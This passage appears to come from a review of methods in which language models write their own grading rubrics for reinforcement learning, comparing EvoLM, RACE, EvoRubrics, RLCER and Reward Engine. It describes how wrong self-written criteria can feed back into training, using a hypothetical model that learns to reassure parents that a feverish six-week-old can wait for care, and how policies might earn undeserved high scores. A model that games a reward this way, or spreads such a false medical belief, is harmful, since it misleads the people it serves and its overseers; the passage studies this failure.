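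Wrong criteria are harder to deal with, because they can separate responses just as sharply as right ones. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a six-week-old baby with a fever can safely wait until morning to see a doctor, so it writes a criterion that rewards reassuring the parent. The judge then gives reassuring answers higher scores. In EvoLM, the policy learns to reassure, so its later answers are more reassuring. EvoLM counts later answers as better, so the rubric writer then gets a higher reward for criteria that favour reassurance. In RACE, the old rubric ranks the reassuring answer first, so a new rubric that ranks an answer recommending the hospital first would be penalised. EvoRubrics could catch the mistake by comparing the new rubric with a physician's. RLCER could catch it only if the question had a known answer.

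A fixed judge stops the policy from changing how the criteria are applied, but it will still apply criteria that are wrong. In EvoLM and RACE, the judge is also a smaller model from the same family as the policy, so it may share some of the policy's errors and biases.

The best reply to the objection is that the policies improved on tests that were not part of the training loop. RACE used no known answers in training, yet its policy got more mathematics and knowledge questions right. This would be hard to explain if its rubrics had only given the model undeserved high scores. EvoLM's rubric writer also helped train models that had played no part in its own training. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, averaged 46.9% after training on EvoLM's rubrics and 45.7% after training on GPT-4.1's. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 65.2% and 64.4%. The differences are small, but rubrics fitted only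 to Qwen3-8B should have done worse than GPT-4.1's.

Li and colleagues suggest that a language model learns much of what good work looks like before it can produce such work reliably, and that writing the criteria down lets training draw on that knowledge. People, too, can often recognise a good proof they could not have found. If they are right, self-written rubrics can help a model do what it already partly knows how to do, but can't correct its misconceptions. The results fit this explanation, with the clearest gains in programming and reasoning, where a model can often recognise a mistake it has just made. The gains are weakest on open-ended answers, where EvoLM's policy got worse, and on the tests outside HealthBench, where the untied version of EvoRubrics scored below the untrained model.

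None of these experiments directly tests the effect of wrong criteria. Researchers could plant a known false belief in a model, much as Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge, and see whether the self-written criteria correct the belief, leave it unchanged or spread it. They could also mix in a few expert-labelled pairs and measure how many are needed to stop the drift. EvoRubrics compares only a full set of physicians' rubrics with none, though most developers could afford something in between.

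Developers can also separate revising the criteria from using them. *Reward Engine* (2026), which builds rewards for agents, tests a reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. A frozen reward can't drift with the policy, and a person has time to inspect it before training begins. But as the policy improves, more of its responses will meet all the criteria, and the developer will have to stop and revise the reward again.
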